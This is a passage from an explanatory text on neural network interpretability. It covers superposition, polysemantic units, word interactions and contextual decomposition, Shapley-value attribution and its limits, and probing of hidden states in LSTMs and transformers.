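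Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument about word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using any invertible matrix in place of the rotation. They say such a space has no privileged basis, meaning its axes are no more special than any other directions. A transformer's residual stream also has no privileged basis.

The argument fails if the next step is not linear. ReLU, a common function, acts on each unit separately and replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves $(0, 1)$ unchanged but turns the rotated version, $(-0.71, 0.71)$, into $(0, 0.71)$. Undoing the rotation then gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is half plural and half past tense, so the rotated network no longer computes the same thing as the original.

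An LSTM's gates have the same effect, because they also act on each unit separately. If "plural" and "past tense" have a unit each, the forget gate can keep one and clear the other. After the rotation, keeping the first unit and clearing the second would turn a full "plural" into half a "plural" and −0.5 of "past tense". A recurrent network therefore benefits from using separate units for information that it must keep and discard at different times. This may explain why the number units are so clean, since the network has to keep the subject's number while it reads and discards other nouns.

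Applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately can encourage a network to align features with its axes, but doesn't guarantee it. For small inputs $\tanh$ is almost a straight line, so it puts little pressure on a plain recurrent network to align features this way if the network's values stay near zero. In one of their small networks, Elhage and colleagues found that training added a positive constant to each unit, which kept the units in the range where ReLU changes nothing.

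### One unit, three apparent meanings

If the axes of a space are arbitrary, its units should be no easier to interpret than directions picked at random. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, represents each sentence with a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in a dataset that gave a unit its highest values.

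The top sentences for unit 221 had a different theme in each of three datasets. In a set of questions from the website Quora, they all asked about the meaning of a song. In sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates, such as 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would naturally label this a unit for song titles.

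Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that came from units, 27 of the 33 that came from random directions, and 4 of the 29 drawn at random. So the patterns are real, but they appear no more often for units than for random directions, as the rotation argument predicts. Across the four datasets, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

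Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences in a dataset that lie farthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and have something in common, even if the direction itself means nothing. People also differ in how readily they see patterns; one annotator found them in 56% of cases and another in 92%.

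Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a unit's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the pairs of a unit and a word showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would give across all four, but someone who used only one dataset would have found many trends that do not hold in general.

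The readings of the sentiment unit and the number units are better supported than that of unit 221. These units come from LSTMs, whose gates make the axes matter, and in both cases researchers changed the units and saw the output change. Karpathy's cells also come from LSTMs, but they lack the evidence from changing the units.

### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a space holds more features than it has dimensions, so no choice of axes gives each feature its own. If the only problem were that the axes are arbitrary, it could be solved by finding the rotation that puts each feature back on its own axis.

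Three features in a plane are enough to show how this works. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = (-0.5, 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

To read a feature from the hidden state, take the dot product of the state with that feature's direction.

| Active features | Read-outs for a, b, c | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
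| a, b and c | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the other two read-outs are wrong but negative, so ReLU removes the error. With two, ReLU still removes the false reading for the inactive feature $c$, and the read-outs correctly identify the active features, but at half the strength they should have. Doubling the read-outs would correct this but make a single active feature read as 2. With all three active, the vectors cancel, and the state is the same as when no feature is active.

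Neither unit in this example can be read on its own. The first is positive for $a$ and negative for both $b$ and $c$, and the second is positive for $b$ and negative for $c$. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Rotating the axes changes how the features are mixed, but it can't give each of the three features its own unit when there are only two units.

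Whether this arrangement is worth its errors depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is present 24.3% of the time and two or more 2.8%. If each is present in 50% of inputs, those figures rise to 37.5% and 50%, and the network would often be wrong.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with a very small network that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then tries to recover it:

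$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features are more important, meaning that errors on them are weighted more heavily in training. With five features and two dimensions, the network trained on features that were always present represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

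Without the ReLU, superposition never appeared, however sparse the features were. The loss of the linear version has roughly this form, where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $I_i$ its importance:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference between them. If the three features in the plane are equally important, with $I_i = 1$, dropping one and keeping the other two at right angles gives a loss of 1. The triangle adds nothing to the first sum, but its six ordered pairs each have a dot product of −0.5, so they add $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$ to the second. Shortening the vectors lowers the total to 1 at best, the same as dropping a feature. With the ReLU, and one feature active at a time, negative interference adds no loss, so the triangle's total falls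 to zero.

A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. Even with this extra room, a network may still not represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same small network with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, in which directions overlap and the network still drops some features, from full representation, in which the network keeps them all.

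Features in language are not independent, and a state that summarises a sentence must hold several at once. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together tend to get directions at right angles, which limits interference between them, while features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions. If this carries over to language models, "singular subject" and "plural subject" would be good candidates for opposite directions.

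Superposition occurred even with an elementwise function in the hidden layer. When features were common, each unit encoded one feature. As features became rarer, more units became polysemantic, and at intermediate levels of rarity both kinds appeared in the same network. Many of the polysemantic units had one main feature that produced their highest values and other features that produced lower ones. Someone who looked only at the ten examples with the highest values would give such a unit a simple label that leaves out much of what it does.

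### Do large models really do this?

There is a good argument that superposition would be efficient for large language models, because they could use far more properties of text than they have dimensions, and most of those properties are rare (few words refer to any one famous person, for instance). That doesn't show that they use it. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their small networks' behaviour would generalise to real networks, and in their 2026 survey Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

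Polysemantic units are common in these models, but they are weak evidence for superposition. The 45-degree rotation produced two mixed units from two features in two dimensions, without superposition. Barez and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic units can arise in networks with enough units for every feature. Sparse autoencoders provide better evidence. They have extracted millions of directions from large models, many of which are easier to interpret than single units, and changing some of them changes what the model writes. However, these methods can find interpretable directions whether or not there is superposition.

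A direct test would count a model's features and compare the total with its number of dimensions, but there is no agreed way to count features. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" and "greyhound" are two features or one. Elhage and colleagues preferred a working definition of a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a unit to. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it gives no way to count the features in a particular model.

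Networks may also be able to compute with features in superposition, not only store them. A layer could then carry out many more operations than it has units, and describing what each unit does would miss most of them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden units to output the absolute values of 100 features. One absolute value takes two ReLU units, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 units can compute only 20 of them exactly. When features were rare enough, every unit became highly polysemantic, and the network usefully approximated the absolute values of more than 20 features.

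A later example that seemed cleaner has turned out to be flawed. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues described a network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 units. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that a side route in the network added a little of each input to the outputs for the others. The units were therefore learning $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ instead of $\text{ReLU}(x)$, where the matrix $M$ describes this mixing.

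Computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest gives an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. On sparse inputs, the network achieved a lower loss than this only when $M$ was present, and up to a point its advantage grew with the size of $M$. When Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with this advantage further without the mixing, the advantage disappeared at once. It had apparently come from fitting the stray term, not from computing 100 functions with 50 units. They could not fully explain how the trained network did this, which is one reason for the "probably" in their title. This criticism does not apply to the absolute-value network, which had no stray term in its targets.

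## Why do the contributions of single words not add up?

The contribution of a word like "good" to a review's score depends on the other words, so clearly labelling every unit of a hidden state would not be enough to determine it. An LSTM processes "good" through gates that the earlier words helped set, then mixes the result with everything it processes afterwards.

### What an interaction is

Suppose a sentiment model scores "good" at +1, "not" at −0.2 and "not good" at −0.8. Adding the two words' scores gives +0.8, which has the right size and the wrong sign. The interaction is the part of the phrase's score that remains after subtracting the words' separate scores:

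$$-0.8 - (1 - 0.2) = -1.6$$

The same idea extends to larger groups. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the model sees only the words in the set $S$, with a score of 0 for no words. The interaction of a group $T$ is its score minus everything that its smaller subsets already account for:

$$I(T) = v(T) - \sum_{S \subsetneq T} I(S)$$

For a single word, $I$ is the word's score. For three words, $I$ is their combined score minus the three single scores and the three pairwise interactions, which leaves the effect that appears only when all three words are present.

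Because "not" and "good" interact, it is ambiguous how much "good" contributes. Adding "good" to an empty text raises the score by 1, but adding it to "not" lowers the score by 0.6, from −0.2 to −0.8. Erasure would therefore mark "good" as a negative word. This correctly describes the effect of deleting "good", but it hides that the model treats the word as praise and that "not" reverses it.

### Where interactions come from

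Both products in an LSTM's cell update, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, mix the current word with the words before it.

Suppose the candidate value for "good" is 0.8 in some unit. With the input gate at 0.9, the network adds 0.72 to the cell, but if "not" has pushed the gate down to 0.1, it adds only 0.08, even though the embedding of "good" is the same. Information about "not" also remains in the hidden state that feeds the next gates, so it can change the effect of every later word. The first word's contribution to the cell is multiplied by the forget gates $f_2 f_3 \cdots f_T$, each of which depends on all the words up to that point. A list with one score per word cannot represent these products. Transformers have them too, because attention weights depend on the words and multiply the vectors that a head moves.

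Interactions also arise without gates, through saturation. A unit that computes $\tanh(1 + 2)$, where the 1 comes from one word and the 2 from another, outputs 0.995. Its derivative there is about 0.01, so saliency assigns both words scores near zero, even though together they moved the unit from 0 nearly to its limit. Deleting one word at a time captures more of the effect, but the output falls by only 0.031 without the 1 and 0.233 without the 2, which together make up about a quarter of 0.995. These drops are small because either word alone would have produced most of the output, 0.762 for the first and 0.964 for the second. Their interaction is therefore 0.995 − 0.762 − 0.964 = −0.731.

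### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed a way to measure interactions inside an LSTM without retraining it or altering its input. Their method, contextual decomposition, takes any phrase in the text and repeats the network's computation while keeping two running accounts, one for the phrase and one for everything else:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

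The $\beta$ vectors hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ vectors hold the rest, including anything the phrase and the other words produce jointly. All four vectors start at zero.

The gates are the first difficulty, because each applies a nonlinear function to a sum of up to four terms: the current word, the two parts of the previous hidden state, and a constant $b$, called the bias. To divide the result among the terms, Murdoch and colleagues add them one at a time, note how much each one changes the function's value, and average over all the orders. For two terms this gives

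$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big([\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)] + [\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)]\big)$$

In the saturated example, the input of 1 gets $(0.762 + 0.031)/2 = 0.396$ and the input of 2 gets $(0.964 + 0.233)/2 = 0.599$. The two shares add up to 0.995. Neither share vanishes, because each input comes first in half of the orders, when the unit is not yet saturated. Four terms have only 24 orders, so this step takes little computation.

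Once each gate is a sum, the products in the cell update become sums of smaller products. Suppose a forget gate of 0.8 consists of 0.3 from the phrase, 0.1 from the other words and 0.4 from the bias, and an old cell value of 1.0 consists of 0.6 from the phrase and 0.4 from the rest:

| Part of the forget gate | Times the phrase's part of the cell (0.6) | Times the rest of the cell (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
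| Phrase (0.3) | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Other words (0.1) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Bias (0.4) | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Contextual decomposition assigns the phrase the two products that involve no other words, 0.18 and 0.24, for a total of 0.42, and assigns the other four, which total 0.38, to the rest. The method treats the input gate and the candidate in the same way, then splits the outer $\tanh$ by averaging over orders again and multiplies both parts by the output gate. After the last word, applying the classifier's weights to $\beta_T$ gives the phrase's score. The interaction in "not good" is the phrase's score minus the scores of "not" and "good", each computed as its own phrase.

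### Tests on reviews

Murdoch and colleagues first checked the scores of single words by comparing each score with the word's weight in a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per word. They did this for two LSTMs, one trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and the other on Yelp reviews.

| Method | Correlation, Stanford Treebank | Correlation, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
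| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Cell decomposition, an earlier method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam, did best on Yelp. But agreement with logistic regression is a doubtful goal. Arras, Osman and colleagues object in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) that the simpler classifier ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. On the treebank, the LSTM was 87.2% accurate and the logistic regression 83.2%, so they did not compute the same thing.

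The tests on phrases are more relevant. In "used to be my favorite", the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. To test this more widely, Murdoch and colleagues collected treebank reviews in which a passage making up one third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive passages from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, the gradient method 0.61, leave one out 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive passages.

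They also computed the interaction for short phrases with a negation. The interactions were mostly positive for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and mostly negative for phrases such as "isn't very interesting", with a clear gap between the two groups. The leave-one-out method, the only other one in the comparison that can produce such interactions, gave scores for the two groups that overlapped around zero.

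All of these tests assume that a good explanation gives "favorite" a positive score wherever it occurs. But a method that measures the effect of deleting the word may correctly give it a negative score, as erasure does for "good" in "not good". The results are therefore good evidence that contextual decomposition recovers a phrase's sentiment apart from its context, but weaker evidence that it divides the LSTM's computation correctly.

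### Which words get the credit for a product?

When a gate multiplies some content, the arithmetic does not determine how much of the result belongs to each factor. In the table of products, contextual decomposition attributes 0.42 to the phrase. Including the 0.06 from the phrase's own content passing through a gate that other words helped to open raises this to 0.48. Counting every product that involves the phrase gives 0.60. In all three cases, the remainder is attributed to everything else, so the total is still the cell value of 0.8.

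Arras and colleagues compared several methods for scoring each input's contribution on a task with a known answer. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. In a sum, each number contributes exactly its own value, so a good method's scores should track the two numbers. Some of the methods work backwards from the output and, at each product, divide the credit between the gate and the content it scales. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), a follow-up on the same tasks, reports that for addition the scores' correlation with the first number was almost 1 when the content received all the credit, 0.29 when the credit was split equally, and 0.01 when it was split in proportion to the two values. One reason may be that a proportional share can be much larger than the total. If the gate is 0.6 and the content −0.5, they sum to 0.1, and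 the gate's share is six times the total.

Contextual decomposition passed the addition test but did poorly on subtraction, perhaps because gates close to 0 or 1 make its averaging over orders less accurate. Subtraction is the better test because, unlike addition, it depends on the order of the numbers. Leave-one-out also failed on subtraction, and it put only about a quarter of its total score on the two numbers that mattered. Even the rule that gives all the credit to the content did worse when *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* used networks with more memory cells, so success with one cell may not carry over to the hundreds in a language model.

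Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, made the choice of products explicit. They counted the phrase, the rest and the bias as three sources and found 15 products in each cell update. The original method credits 5 of these to the phrase. Their generalised contextual decomposition lets the researcher pick a different set. For verb agreement, they also credited a subject with its own content when other words open the gate, as in the 0.48 above. They reasoned that the subject fixes the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when the network needs it.

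They applied this to the language model in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the number units, using sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets". They checked how often the network still chose the right verb form when it used only part of its computation.

| Subject and second noun | Whole network | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without the biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
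| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The biases alone nearly always favour a singular verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts a singular by default and a plural only with evidence from the subject. Frequency alone does not explain this default, since the plural forms in the test occurred more than five times as often in the training text. The network also defaults to "he" over "she", but "he" was nearly four times as frequent. A word-by-word heat map would not show either default, because neither comes from a word in the sentence.

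The apparent size of the default also depends on where the bias comes in the averaging. Murdoch and colleagues had found that their results improved if the bias always came first. Jumelet and colleagues initially did the same, then realised after their paper had been reviewed that this gives the biases more credit. For simple sentences with a singular subject, accuracy without the biases was 7.7% with the bias first and 69.7% when averaging over all orders. The conclusion about defaults still held after the change. The removal experiments of Lakretz and colleagues give it some independent support, since removing the plural unit reduced accuracy even on "the boys near the cars greet", where both nouns require a plural verb.

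The averaging also weakens the claim that a phrase's score comes from the phrase alone. In the $\tanh$ example, an input of 1 gets 0.396 when the other input is 2 but 0.762 when the other input is 0. If the first input is the phrase and the second is the rest of the sentence, words outside the phrase have almost halved its share. Contextual decomposition does not split the output gate, which also depends on those words. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) argues that a phrase's score should not be the sum of its words' scores and should not depend on the phrase's context. Contextual decomposition meets the first condition but not, strictly, the second.

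### Do interactions follow syntax?

Despite these problems, interactions can be informative about how a network composes a sentence. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used contextual decomposition to measure how far the joint contribution of two groups of words, $A$ and $B$, departs from the sum of their separate contributions:

$$DI(A, B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

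The measure of interaction between two words is 0 if their contributions simply add. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", the word "trick" is one grammatical link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the". If an LSTM composes phrases according to grammar, "trick" should interact most with "questions".

Words close together in a sentence interact more regardless of grammar, so Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs the same distance apart. Among these, the interaction generally fell as the number of grammatical links between the two words grew, most clearly for words far apart in the sentence. The LSTM had only read text from left to right and had never received a grammatical analysis.

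They then studied how a network learns such patterns, using artificial text in which an opening symbol always predicts a closing symbol several symbols later, as "either" predicts "or". The symbols in between were random in one version of the text, while in the other they formed sequences that also appeared often elsewhere in the training text. The networks trained with these familiar sequences failed to predict the closing symbol when tested with new sequences in between, so they seemed never to have learned the rule.

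When Saphra and Lopez used contextual decomposition to isolate the opening symbol's contribution, they found instead that these networks had learned its link to the closing symbol sooner than the others. But the opening symbol also interacted strongly with the familiar sequence, and this interaction grew during training. Saphra and Lopez take this as evidence that LSTMs build longer relations out of shorter ones they have already learned, and then depend on those shorter ones.

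That reading depends on credit being divided correctly between the phrase and its interactions. Saphra and Lopez report that the parts add up to the network's output with a relative error below $10^{-5}$, but they point out that this check does not test that division, which their measure uses.

### Shapley values

The averaging in contextual decomposition is a small-scale use of the Shapley value. Applied to a whole text of $n$ words, the same averaging gives word $i$ the value

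$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the invented example, "good" changes the score by +1 when it is added first and by −0.6 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. "Not" changes the score by −0.2 or −1.8, so its value is −1.0. The two values add up to −0.8, the total change from adding both words. Each word's value is its own score plus half of the interaction of −1.6. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that Shapley values always split an interaction equally among its members, and offers a method that follows small steps from one input to another and can divide the interaction unequally.

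Because of the equal split, the Shapley values don't show whether a model reverses the meaning of "good". A model with no interactions, in which "good" always contributes 0.2 and "not" always contributes −1.0, would get the same two values for this phrase.

People often defend Shapley values as the only scores with certain desirable properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version of this with four conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent inputs get zero, interchangeable inputs get equal scores, and an input whose contribution never falls from one model to another does not get a lower score in the second. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such theorems hold only once $v$ is fixed. The value of $v$ for "good" without "not" could come from a one-word text, a text with a mask in place of "not", or one with a vector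 of zeros there. These can give different values, and the uniqueness theorem does not determine which to use.

Interaction indices measure the effects of groups of words separately instead of including them in the scores of single words. Researchers first extended attribution to pairs of words and then, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes, to larger groups and whole spans of text. These effects are hard to compute because there are so many groups. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs but more than a million subsets ($2^{20}$), and an exact calculation may have to run the model on every subset. A text of 1,000 words has about eight trillion groups of five.

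### What additive scores cannot tell

Even with unlimited computing power, a single score per input may not answer someone's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

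A case with one input shows the problem. Let the baseline be $x = 0$ and the actual input $x = 2$, and take three models: $|x - 1| - 1$, $1 - |x - 1|$, and a model that always outputs 0. All three output 0 at both points, so any complete method must give $x$ a score of 0 in all three. But increasing $x$ slightly from 2 raises the output of the first model, lowers that of the second and leaves the third unchanged.

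Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, provided the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Suppose a user wants to tell from the score which of two behaviours a model has. If the test is guaranteed to recognise the first behaviour with probability $p$, it can guarantee to recognise the second with probability at most $1 - p$, which random guessing can also achieve.

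The guarantee covers the worst possible model, and the scores might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores showed which way an output would move when an input changed, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which makes sense because both questions are about how the output responds to small changes in the input.

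The theorems assume inputs that can vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so they apply more directly to the coordinates of an embedding than to a word that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues ran no experiments on text, but their remedy also applies to text. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. In one example with ten inputs and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which the model is sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms.

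Correlated features cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves that scores for groups can succeed in these cases. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every feature. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable ranking but leaves interchangeable features tied.

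### Searching for the interactions that matter

If only a few of the many possible interactions are large, a method could look for those and skip the rest. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for texts of up to about 1,000 words or sentences, where earlier methods for interactions had stopped at about 20. In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", the combination of "never" and "fails" expresses praise. Methods that score single words mark both words as positive, while SPEX finds the pair.

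It replaces many different selections of words with a mask, records the model's output each time, and describes the results with a Fourier transform. Each group of words $T$ gets a coefficient

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

where $S$ runs over all the sets of words that could remain visible. For "not good", the pair's coefficient is $(0 + 0.2 - 1 - 0.8)/4 = -0.4$, a quarter of the interaction.

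Computing every coefficient this way would again take $2^n$ runs. SPEX instead chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into a limited number of bins, and it can measure only the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one large coefficient. Shifting the masks in a planned way either flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in its group. The pattern of flips therefore identifies the group, and SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels.

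Kang and colleagues tested how well the result predicted the model's output on new random masks, and found it up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately. On one question whose answer depended on three of 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction was among exactly the sentences that human annotators had marked.

Kang and colleagues also examined a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They told it about a runaway trolley heading away from five people and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX identified a four-way interaction between these two words, "pulling" and "lever" that pushed toward the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle, in which the trolley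 is heading toward the people. The interaction fits that explanation, but one prompt cannot establish it.

SPEX still needs tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses another regularity. When a large group of words interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. The method fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked text and extracts the interactions from the trees, which take little compute to run. A tree that splits on whether "never" is present and then on whether "fails" is present represents their interaction directly. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The trees do worse when a group interacts but its subgroups do not, as could happen with an idiom whose words have no effect on their own.

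*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that in fine-tuned language models, only a small fraction of interactions are large and most are close to zero. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) finds that ProxySPEX loses accuracy by discarding small coefficients, and that keeping them requires much more computation. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, avoids this trade-off, but an older method outperforms it when enough model runs are allowed.

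The same tools work on a model's parts as well as on its input. Butler and colleagues switched off different combinations of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and used the interactions between heads to decide which ones to remove. The resulting smaller models answered history questions more accurately than models pruned by scoring each head separately. But measuring interactions does not always justify the extra runs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the heads that the same model needs for arithmetic problems, and a method that ignores interactions did about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500. The comparison was not quite even, since ProxySPEX normally uses 5,000 runs for such a search.

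SPEX and ProxySPEX both learn from texts with many words masked, and their accuracy is measured on such texts too. A language model may treat these texts very differently from ordinary sentences, as happened when Feng and colleagues cut questions down to a word or two. Some of the interactions the methods find could therefore be caused by the masking. The methods also do not explain how a model combines the words in a group. Butler and colleagues see finding the important combinations as a first step, before studying the model's internals.

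## If information can be read from a vector, does the model use it?

Probes are the usual way to read information from a hidden state. To build one for grammatical number, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences, saves the hidden state $h$ at a chosen point in each, and labels it "singular" or "plural". The model stays fixed, and training adjusts only the probe. In its simplest form, the probe computes

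$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, so a probe can find a feature that is spread over many units. The probe's accuracy on new sentences, compared with always guessing the most common label, shows how well a linear classifier can recover the property. Even if accuracy is low, the state may still hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

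### Using probes to test a strategy

Probes can also help to show which procedure a network follows. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, trained GRUs with 15 hidden units to solve expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one number, operator or bracket at a time. A network could do this recursively, by working out each bracket separately and storing the unfinished outer results until they are needed. It could also do it cumulatively, by keeping one running total for the whole expression and tracking whether to add or subtract the next number. Both procedures give the right answer, but their intermediate values differ. After the "3", the recursive procedure holds −1, the value of the current bracket, while the cumulative procedure holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

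Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict these intermediate values from the best GRU's hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the true values for the cumulative procedure and at 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe predicted with 93% accuracy whether the cumulative procedure was adding or subtracting.

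The cumulative probes did badly on expressions like (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), which should be easy for the cumulative strategy because no numbers follow the closing brackets. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU only roughly approximates that strategy. Comparing two procedures on the same hidden states gives better evidence than one accuracy figure, but it doesn't show that the GRU computes its answer from the running total.

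### When the probe learns the task itself

A hidden state usually preserves the identity of the current word. A powerful probe could therefore memorise that "dog" is a noun, even if the model never sorted words by part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for ELMo, a 2018 model that produces word vectors with bidirectional LSTMs.

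| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the largest one raises accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech and by 21.6 points on random tags. The large probe's 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

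*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes, so the best probe for the control task just memorises each word's tag. Selectivity may therefore show how well a probe memorises words, but not how well it could learn to use context. Even a highly selective probe wouldn't show whether the model uses parts of speech.

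### Removing the information

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its hidden states should make it perform worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and then removed what it had found. For a probe with a single direction $w$, the removal is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\, w$$

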